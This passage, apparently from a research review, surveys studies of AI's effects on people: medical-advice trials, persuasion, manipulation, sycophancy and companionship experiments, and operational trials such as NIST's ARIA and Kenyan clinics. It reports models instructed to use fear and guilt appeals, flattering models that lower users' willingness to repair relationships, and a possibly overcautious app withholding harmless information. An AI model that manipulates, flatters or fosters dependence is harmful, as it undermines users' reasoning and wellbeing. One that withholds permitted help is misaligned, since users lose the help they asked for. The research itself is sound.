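Romero-Severson and colleagues' recommendation to give up on statistical significance is more doubtful. They argue that people and circumstances vary too much for formal tests, and that researchers should instead describe in detail how people use AI. Description was valuable in both studies, since close reading of the notebooks changed the interpretation of a much larger trial. But a developer also needs to know whether people would have done just as well without the model, which observation alone can't show.

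### Newer models and expert users

Nobody seems to have published a randomized laboratory trial with 2026 models yet, so the best available evidence on novices in the laboratory comes from models more than a year old. The first such trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, according to METR. Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes the result as a snapshot of mid-2025 and says that the organisation wants to repeat the study.

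Even a perfect repeat of the trial couldn't measure whether AI helps with the parts of a real project that Active Site left out, such as finding suppliers, setting up a laboratory or joining the tasks together. Participants could use the models only during sessions and had no software built to guide them through laboratory work. Righetti notes that such tools can take months to appear after a model's release.

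There is even less evidence about experts. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists may benefit more from AI because they can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers. An experienced biologist would probably have caught many of the mistakes in the DNA plans, but could also have made a correct plan without help, so uplift on such a task would not necessarily be larger. Threat models involving experts mostly concern work that is hard even for them, such as designing something new.

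Such a trial would be much more difficult to run. Righetti expects expert teams to be harder to recruit than students, and success to be harder to define when there is no established result to compare with. Research that could be misused would also need stricter oversight. He recommends starting with pilot studies now, because the methods will probably take several attempts to get right.

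## Do people make better decisions with a model's advice?

Many people ask chatbots about their health. In a large randomized study, members of the public who consulted a model were worse at working out what might be wrong than those who looked things up in their usual way, and no better at deciding what care they needed. This was the case even though models can already pass medical licensing exams. Results for doctors and medical students are mixed.

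### Ten scenarios and four groups

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems people might face at home, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised each one until they agreed on the right response. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to decide what mattered.

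Each participant read one or two scenarios and chose between five responses: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions behind their choice. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, had drawn up lists of relevant conditions for scoring.

Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. The researchers collected 600 responses per group and also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

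| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Participants with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | under about 48% | about 43% |

The control figures are estimates from the study's other results. The controls' odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants with a model (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that controls named one less than about 48% of the time.

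The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, and all tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. With 600 responses per group, the confidence interval for each model's effect extends about 6 percentage points either side of the estimate, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because most people gave two responses, which are not fully independent.

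As with the novices answering biology questions, the models did much better alone than people did with them. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*) that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". His explanation fits the results for naming conditions better than those for choosing a response. The models alone chose the right response only 56% of the time on average, so even a user who passed on every detail and followed the advice would often have chosen the wrong response.

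### Where the information went missing

When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversations with participants, they named one about 69% of the time, and participants included one in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time. The larger drop therefore came after the models had mentioned a relevant condition.

The first loss occurred partly because participants left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, some because the model asked.

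The models also made mistakes. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain. One was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. In another conversation, the model gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which weren't central to the problem. Sometimes a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the participant gave more detail.

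The second loss occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Two participants seem to have judged the advice partly by its manner, and one said the AI "seemed pretty confident".

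Some of this loss depends on the scoring. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it included any relevant condition, and they did not penalize wrong ones. Participants who copied every condition the model mentioned would have scored about 69%, even though most of those conditions would have been irrelevant. A model answering alone could also have benefited from listing many possibilities. The 60-point gap between models and participants is therefore a poor measure of how much useful advice people missed.

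### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. They then made 60 comparisons, one for each combination of model, scenario and outcome. In 56 of them, the model's MedQA score was higher than the score of participants using it. In several cases the model scored above 80% and participants scored below 20%.

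The exam scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios participants would find difficult, so a developer couldn't have used them to work out where its users needed more help. Some of these scores are rough, since there were only six questions about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain.

The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they told to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients chose the right response 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the real participants' rates. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or none did.

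Simulated patients were only slightly better than exam questions at predicting which scenarios real people would struggle with. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher at choosing a response and no higher at naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because each rests on ten scenarios. The researchers added the tests without human participants after registering their study, and they used only one model and one prompt to simulate patients. A more careful simulation might predict better, but researchers would need to check it against real people.

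Simulated patients make it easy to compare models under the same conditions. *The Patient Is Always Right?*, an October 2026 paper on whether models defer to a patient's beliefs about a diagnosis, tests nine models with the same simulated patient. The nine include Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which people can use for free.

### Would newer models help more?

The three models in the Nature Medicine study were already old when it appeared in February 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better too. No one seems to have repeated the study with 2026 models and members of the public yet, so the evidence on newer models is indirect.

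Newer models still give some dangerous advice. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares GPT-5.5 with two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tests OpenAI's consumer health product, launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 cases and varied details such as whether family or friends played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. It recognised strokes, but advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues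 that the artificial format of such tests contributes to the failures. Neither study had human participants.

Missing information can also make a newer model's advice less safe. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another model rated the safety of the advice from 1 to 7, with or without a description of the person asking. For highly vulnerable people, such as someone with a chronic illness, little money and no one to help, the rating fell from 5 to 3 when the description was included.

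The researchers then added as many as five facts to the questions, choosing those users said they would be most likely to mention. This did not close the gap, nor did adding the facts professionals considered most relevant. The exact scores deserve little weight because the researchers didn't formally validate the AI judge against human experts. But the result suggests that evaluators can't assume users will supply everything the model needs.

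*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a model designed to prompt users for missing information. Its first replies included a clarifying question 87.7% of the time, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary model. People who tried both on their own health questions found the new model more helpful and better tailored to their situation, though they had no clear preference for using it in future. These findings don't show whether people made better decisions, which would be more useful to know.

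AI systems may still be weak at asking good questions. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), a study of 120 telehealth consultations, some of the largest gaps between an AI system and doctors were in taking a thorough medical history and checking that patients had understood. Better history-taking could reduce the first loss that Bean and colleagues found, and checking understanding could reduce the second. A developer could test this by giving two groups of users the same model and instructing it to ask questions and confirm understanding with only one group.

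### Invented symptoms and real patients

The participants in Bean and colleagues' study were paid £2.25 to take part and didn't have the symptoms they were reading about. A real patient can notice new symptoms and answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover. They may also be frightened, in pain or reluctant to mention something embarrassing, so it is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse. The researchers used invented cases to limit the risk to participants, and recommend moving towards more realistic conditions once models do well on the invented ones.

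Researchers have begun to study real patients. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a supervised trial with 98 clinic patients. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) covers users of the Google Health app who were preparing for their own appointments. Its main analysis includes only people who had a substantive health conversation with the AI agent they were assigned, so it can't show the overall effect of offering people the tool. The study also excluded pregnant people and people with known mental health disorders, who may need particularly careful advice.

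### Doctors and medical students

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one rare blood vessel disease, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. The model may have helped so much because it supplied specialist knowledge that the students lacked.

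Another trial with students had a very different result. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, access to a model made teams neither faster nor more accurate at handling simulated injuries. In three of the 18 scenarios, every team with a model chose a wrong answer. These teams often deferred to the model and talked less among themselves. The trial doesn't show how much harm this deference did, because it was a small pilot and the researchers suspect that badly written prompts also contributed to the poor results.

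Experienced professionals don't always benefit from AI advice. Bean and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI, and doctors using language models diagnosed cases only marginally better than doctors without them. In both cases, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes earlier evidence as limited and mixed on whether language models improve doctors' diagnoses in realistic settings.

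### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both can occur in the same group of users, and together they can make people who use a model less accurate than the model alone.

Suppose a model gives the right advice to 90 out of 100 patients. Eighteen of those 90 reject it and make the wrong decision. Five of the other ten notice that their advice is wrong, and three of those five find the right answer.

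| Model's advice | Patients | Follow it | Reject it | Decide correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 90 | 72 | 18 | 72 |
| Wrong | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 77 | 23 | 75 |

The model is right 90% of the time, but the patients using it are right only 75% of the time, even though they catch half of its mistakes. In every 100 decisions, they lose 18 correct ones through under-reliance, by rejecting the model's correct advice, and gain only three by correcting the model. If they would have been right 60% of the time without it, an uplift study would still find a benefit of 15 percentage points.

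A more accurate model would help these patients less than its score suggests. If it were right 98% of the time and they treated its advice the same way, their accuracy would rise only from 75% to about 79%.

Following every recommendation would make 90% of the decisions in the table correct, but it wouldn't necessarily be safer than rejecting some of them. If the ten wrong recommendations tell people with emergencies to stay at home, correcting three of them could matter more than wrongly rejecting 18 correct recommendations about minor complaints. Researchers therefore need to report which mistakes people accept, as well as how many.

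Surveys of behaviour can't show whether people follow a model's advice too often or too rarely. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, found that 30 of 63 people who used chatbots for health information had followed the advice, and 12 had cross-checked it. Without knowing whether the advice was right, nobody can tell how many of them should have followed it.

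Experiments can measure reliance by showing people advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people with medical training answer an exam question, read an AI analysis and can then change their answer. Recording the first answer separates people who were persuaded from those who already agreed, but committing to an answer may make some people reluctant to change it.

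*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) gives each participant four correct and four incorrect AI answers, with links and a search tool for checking them. If the AI were right 90% of the time, eight answers would include fewer than one mistake on average, so the researchers would learn little about over-reliance. But people who see wrong answers half the time may become more suspicious than they would be of a model that is usually right.

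## How are effects on beliefs, mood and dependence measured?

Researchers measure people's political views, mood and attachment to a chatbot before and after they use a model, then compare the results with those of a control group. They can't score changes in these as right or wrong, as they can a patient's decision. In such studies, one conversation with a leading model moved political opinions by roughly 9 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, though most of the shift faded within months. In a four-week trial, people became more attached to warmer models, but their wellbeing changed little on average. Nearly all of this research used models that were already public.

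### What single replies can't show

*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that most safety tests miss harms that develop through repeated use.

Most tests examine one prompt and one reply, so they can miss effects that develop over time. Suppose a lonely user describes a bad day, and the chatbot replies that it is always there to listen. The reply is harmless by itself, but the same reply every evening for three months might make the user less likely to call a friend. Models are also more likely to express feelings or claim a relationship with the user after several turns than in their first reply.

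Ibrahim and colleagues also object that standard sets of prompts don't account for differences between users. Models adapt their responses to who the user seems to be, and researchers have found that models respond more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English. Someone who confides in a chatbot as a friend may likewise get different replies from someone who uses it as a tool.

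Finally, they point out that most tests measure what a model writes, not how it affects the reader. Long conversations with a simulated user can help with the first problem, but not with this one.

### How to measure a change of mind

In a typical persuasion study, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign some of them to talk with a model instructed to argue for one side. The control group either has no conversation or talks with a model about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again.

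Suppose average agreement rises from 40 to 53 in the persuasion group and from 40 to 42 in the control group. The estimated effect is 11 points, because ratings would apparently have risen by 2 points anyway. Collecting a rating beforehand makes the estimate more precise and lets researchers see who changed sides, but it may also reveal to participants what the researchers are looking for.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The team included researchers from the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which supports testing whole conversations. A month later, 36% to 42% of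 GPT-4o's effect remained.

Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. The researchers attribute this to the training OpenAI did after the model's initial training on large amounts of text. They estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points. So a developer can't assume that an update will be as persuasive as the version it replaces, even if the underlying model is the same size.

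Telling models to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also trained a second model to choose, at each turn, the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 options. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A test of the ordinary product can therefore understate what a determined propagandist could achieve. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

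### Persuasion compared with human experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants to be persuaded. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues. Participants were not told whether they were talking with a person or a model.

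| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with an unrelated chat |
| --- | --- |
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 to 14 points |

The models' advantage seems to come largely from how much they can write. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted persuasion, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. To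 find out whether a model misleads people, researchers therefore need to check its claims rather than rely on users' impressions.

One experiment measured behaviour as well as opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. Donations are better evidence of influence than stated intentions to give, though people might be much harder to persuade when more money is at stake.

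In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again. Among people who had discussed political issues a median of ten months earlier, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one. They had not pre-registered this follow-up, but its length makes it unusually useful, because a shift that persists for months is unlikely to come only from participants trying to please the researchers. However, one conversation can't show what would happen if someone discussed politics with the same chatbot every day.

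In both studies, researchers instructed the models to persuade. The results are therefore more relevant to cases where someone sets up a chatbot to persuade people than to cases where an ordinary user asks a neutral question about an election.

### Do manipulative replies change more minds?

Google DeepMind tested whether manipulative wording predicts changes in belief and behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India for studies of public policy, finance and health.

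Some participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro when it was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked with the same model when it had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive them. The control group read cards with one-sided arguments. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition, investing part of a bonus or giving up some of it for a trial of a food supplement. At the end, the researchers explained that the supplements and campaign groups were fictitious.

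In the public policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their views or acted on them. In finance, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening beliefs people already leaned towards, and in health it was better at getting people to switch sides. It had no clear advantage on any measure of behaviour.

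Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups. These correlations don't show that appealing to fear makes a model less persuasive, because the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. The researchers also examined many combinations without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the correlations may be due to chance.

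Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effect, though it can still reveal a tendency a developer would want to remove. The results also varied by setting, with Gemini most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the control cards were unusually persuasive. Participants in India usually responded differently from those in the UK and the US, so a developer that tests only British or American volunteers could misjudge how a model affects people elsewhere.

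### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Researchers have to follow people for longer to study mood and dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

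The four main outcomes, all self-reported, were loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly overall. But every participant had a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of holidays or the time of year.

Because assignment was random, the trial can show what difference the type of chatbot made. After adjustment for time spent, people who used either of the two voices were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who used text. The estimated difference in loneliness was only 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

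Adjusting for usage time makes even this small difference hard to interpret. People used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day on average and text for 4.4 minutes. Comparing people who spent six minutes a day on either one therefore matches typical voice users with unusually keen text users, which can undo some of the balance that random assignment created. A developer choosing between the two designs would also want to know the total effect, including any harm from the extra time people spend with a more engaging voice.

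The findings about heavy use are correlational, because participants were not randomly assigned an amount of use. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they spent less time with others, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. Heavy use may have caused this, but a participant whose relationship ended in the second week might also have become lonelier and turned to the chatbot more. Researchers would need to randomly vary how much people use the model to separate these explanations.

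The trial may also have missed early changes in dependence, because the first measurement came after a week of use.

### Warm and flattering models

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that varied a model's warmth. The researchers, mainly from the AI Security Institute and Oxford, altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, a model with publicly available weights, to create five versions. These ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that sought a close relationship with the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to a version and asked them to talk with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

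At first, participants found the warmer versions more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A developer that compares two personalities in a single session could therefore overestimate how much people will like the warmer one in the long run.

The results for attachment were different. Over the month, participants with warmer versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future. These effects were strongest with a moderately warm version, so a study comparing only the coldest and warmest versions would have underestimated them.

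The researchers also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about half as high after a single conversation, which implies a rate of roughly 28%, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the month-long and single-conversation studies. On average, warmer versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes than colder ones, partly because many people said goodbye even to the coldest version. The behavioural evidence that warmth increases attachment is therefore weaker than the questionnaire evidence.

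Warmth had no detectable effect on wellbeing. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another.) People felt slightly better immediately after talking with a warmer model, but this benefit shrank over the month. Emotional health ended slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations, among people who discussed personal and emotional topics than among those who discussed politics.

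More worryingly, about 23% of participants grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the model less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person would develop this pattern, an increase of about 4 percentage points. For warm models combined with emotional topics, the estimate was one more person for every 11. The pattern is a possible early sign of dependence but isn't enough to diagnose it. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so the end of the study may have caused part of the increase.

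Flattery can affect people's judgement as well as their attachment. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which participants considered conflicts between people and received either flattering or less flattering responses from a model. In one experiment, flattery raised people's confidence that they were right by about 2.1 points on the rating scale and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 1.4 points. Estimates from another experiment were smaller, about 1 point and half a point.

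People who received flattering responses rated them as better and said they were more likely to use the model again. User ratings could therefore reward the behaviour that makes people less willing to apologise. This is a practical concern for developers, since OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. But people saying they would return is weak evidence of dependence. To measure it, researchers would have to see whether people kept coming back and what they gave up to do so.

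### What averages and short trials can hide

A small average effect can hide serious harm to a small share of users. Suppose a warmer model lowers the emotional health of 2% of its users by two standard deviations, a very large drop, and has no effect on anyone else. The average would fall by only 0.04 standard deviations, which is within the confidence interval in Kirk and colleagues' trial. If the model had a million users, 20,000 of them would be badly affected.

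Averages can mislead about persuasion in the same way. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. The second result might matter more in a close vote, because more people would change sides. In the comparison with human experts, 48% of people who initially opposed the position argued to them supported it after talking with the model, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with human persuaders. It would help if more studies reported the share of people who changed sides alongside the average.

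The participants were mostly paid volunteers. Payment keeps people talking with a model they might otherwise abandon or never have tried. It can also limit heavy use if people stop once they have done the required minutes. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged about 28 minutes. These results provide little evidence about someone who talks with a companion chatbot for several hours every night.

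People who are ill, isolated or in crisis may be less likely to volunteer for studies, and researchers have good reason not to expose them to a model that could make them worse. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using simulated users in some of these cases, but warn that simulations can misrepresent marginalised groups.

Longer studies can lose many of their participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with AI characters. About a year later, only 439 answered again, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers found that sustained companionship use predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. They adjusted for dropout statistically, but such adjustments depend on assumptions about the people who left, who may have done so because their lives had improved or because they had become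 seriously unwell. The survey also can't establish that the companions caused the lower wellbeing, because nobody was assigned to use one.

### Which studies came before a release?

| Study | Model tested | Status of the model | Main outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 19 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | Already public, plus versions trained for the study | Self-reported opinions |
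| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 | Apparently already public | Self-reported opinions; donations |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | Some tests probably ran before release | Self-reported beliefs; petitions and choices about money |
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Already public | Self-reported loneliness, social contact and dependence |
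| Kirk and colleagues | Five versions of Llama 3.1 70B | Original already public; altered versions made for the study | Self-reported attachment and wellbeing; saying goodbye |

The Gemini study is the clearest example of this kind of research contributing to a release. Google DeepMind included some of the study's results in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, a type of document developers usually publish when they release a model.

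Other developers could test persuasion before release too, because each participant needs only one short conversation. A four-week trial is much harder to fit in before release, particularly if the developer keeps changing the model. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using a human study to establish which model behaviours affect people, then testing later models for those behaviours automatically, which would take less work. Akbulut and colleagues' results suggest that counting manipulative tactics isn't reliable enough for this yet.

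The method looks more promising for warmth. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how strongly 100 models sought a relationship with the user, and compared the ratings with those of their own five versions of Llama. The typical model released in 2025 fell between the unaltered Llama and the moderately warm version that produced the most attachment. A developer could rate an unreleased model the same way and use the trial results to estimate its effect. But the estimate would rest on one altered model and four weeks of use by UK adults. A new model with the same warmth rating might affect people differently if it flattered them more or spoke aloud, so the developer would still need to check the estimate by testing the model with people.

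## What do operational trials add?

Operational trials, in which people use a model for real or realistic work, can reveal problems that depend on how people fit it into their day. For example, an AI assistant in Kenyan clinics had little measurable effect on diagnosis and treatment errors in its first month. It did better after the clinics fixed the software and coached their staff. But a trial can miss a harm that nobody is measuring. In April 2025, users in a live test liked a new version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew days later because it flattered people.

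### Users with their own goals

Users in an operational trial are freer than participants in most uplift studies to decide what to ask and whether to use the model at all. They may find unplanned uses, such as asking a clinic's symptom checker to explain a bill. Staff may ignore a tool that interrupts their existing routines, or click away its warnings without reading them. Their decisions can also have real consequences, such as a patient getting the wrong medicine or a longer queue in the waiting room.

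There are several kinds of operational trial, and some take place only once a release has begun:

| Kind of trial | Who uses the model | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Field test | Recruited people doing realistic tasks | Can finish before any release |
| Pilot in one organisation | Staff or customers doing what they normally do | Before release if the developer provides early access, otherwise after |
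| A/B test | A random sample of existing users, compared with users who keep the old version | Before an update reaches everyone |
| Staged release | A small or selected group that the developer gradually widens | After release has begun, but before everyone has access |

Field tests give researchers the most control. In Schwartz and colleagues' description, researchers observe people over several sessions in semi-controlled conditions, which can reveal rare situations that single-question tests miss. Pilots and A/B tests are more realistic, but their participants are actual patients, employees or customers, so a mistake can hurt someone.

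### Three levels of testing at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested AI applications at three levels in the pilot of its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were to discuss a TV series without giving away the plot, plan a meal around someone's dietary needs, and plan a trip.

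These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones. Plot spoilers represented private or dangerous information, and invented landmarks represented false claims that a model makes with confidence.

In the pilot described in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), evaluators doing model testing used a fixed list of three to eight prompts per task. Red teamers tried to make the applications break their rules. Any adult living in the United States could sign up for red teaming, and 457 people did. Field testers asked about shows, meals and trips to suit their own preferences, then filled in a questionnaire. Annotators also assessed 508 of the pilot's conversations.

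NIST (2025) published example risk scores for three applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher is worse:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The travel planner did well on five prewritten questions, mostly about a trip to Baltimore, but did worse when people used it. The meal planner did worst on the prewritten prompts, which included requests for vegetarian hamburgers and for hamburgers "the more raw, the better". Few field testers are likely to have asked for raw hamburgers. Demanding prewritten prompts can therefore reveal faults that ordinary users rarely encounter, but they can't measure how often users encounter them.

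The TV guide had its worst score in field testing. Field testers strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers, but they rated its helpfulness and completeness as only middling. It may have avoided spoilers by withholding harmless information, which NIST also counts as breaking the rules. Annotators found some rule-breaking in these conversations. Testers may have missed some spoilers, since someone who hasn't seen a series can't always recognise one.

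These scores are only a rough guide to what each level can find, because they combine different questions at different levels. Annotators answered five of the questions at all three levels, including whether the application had broken its rules. On that question, the travel planner scored 3.00 in model testing, 3.87 in red teaming and 3.42 in field testing, a much smaller gap between prewritten prompts and real people. Red teaming produced a worse score than field testing for all three applications, as expected when people are trying to cause failures.

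Realistic conversations are also hard to judge. In one set of 741 judgements about whether an application had broken its rules, annotators couldn't decide in 111. The published scores have no margins of error. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) recommends using this kind of scoring to describe a system for now, rather than to compare systems directly.

In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's Mark Przybocki says human testers can reveal effects "not known ahead of time". The pilot was only a modest test of this, because NIST set the main tasks and each session was a single conversation. In a questionnaire straight after the session, testers said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, but their answers couldn't show whether they did or what happened next.

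### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied real decisions at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda gave half of these officers AI Consult, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model was already public, so the trial tested a new product rather than a new model.

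AI Consult checks the clinician's notes each time they finish a section of the patient's record. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem and a yellow bell if it has optional advice. For a possible safety problem, it shows a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. The clinician can still leave the decision unchanged.

An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button. Penda's reviewers checked 100 of its cases and found nothing unsafe, but clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda therefore made the new version automatic and tested when the advice should appear. If it came only when the patient was leaving for the pharmacy, the clinician had often already explained the treatment and felt awkward about changing it. When there was no green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

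Penda randomly assigned clinicians within each of 15 clinics, so that both groups saw similar patients. The trial covered nearly 40,000 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Fifty-seven clinicians used AI Consult and 49 did not. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which group the clinician was in. The main analysis began in March, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool.

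| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI Consult | Visits with an error, with AI Consult | Relative reduction, main period | Relative reduction, first month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
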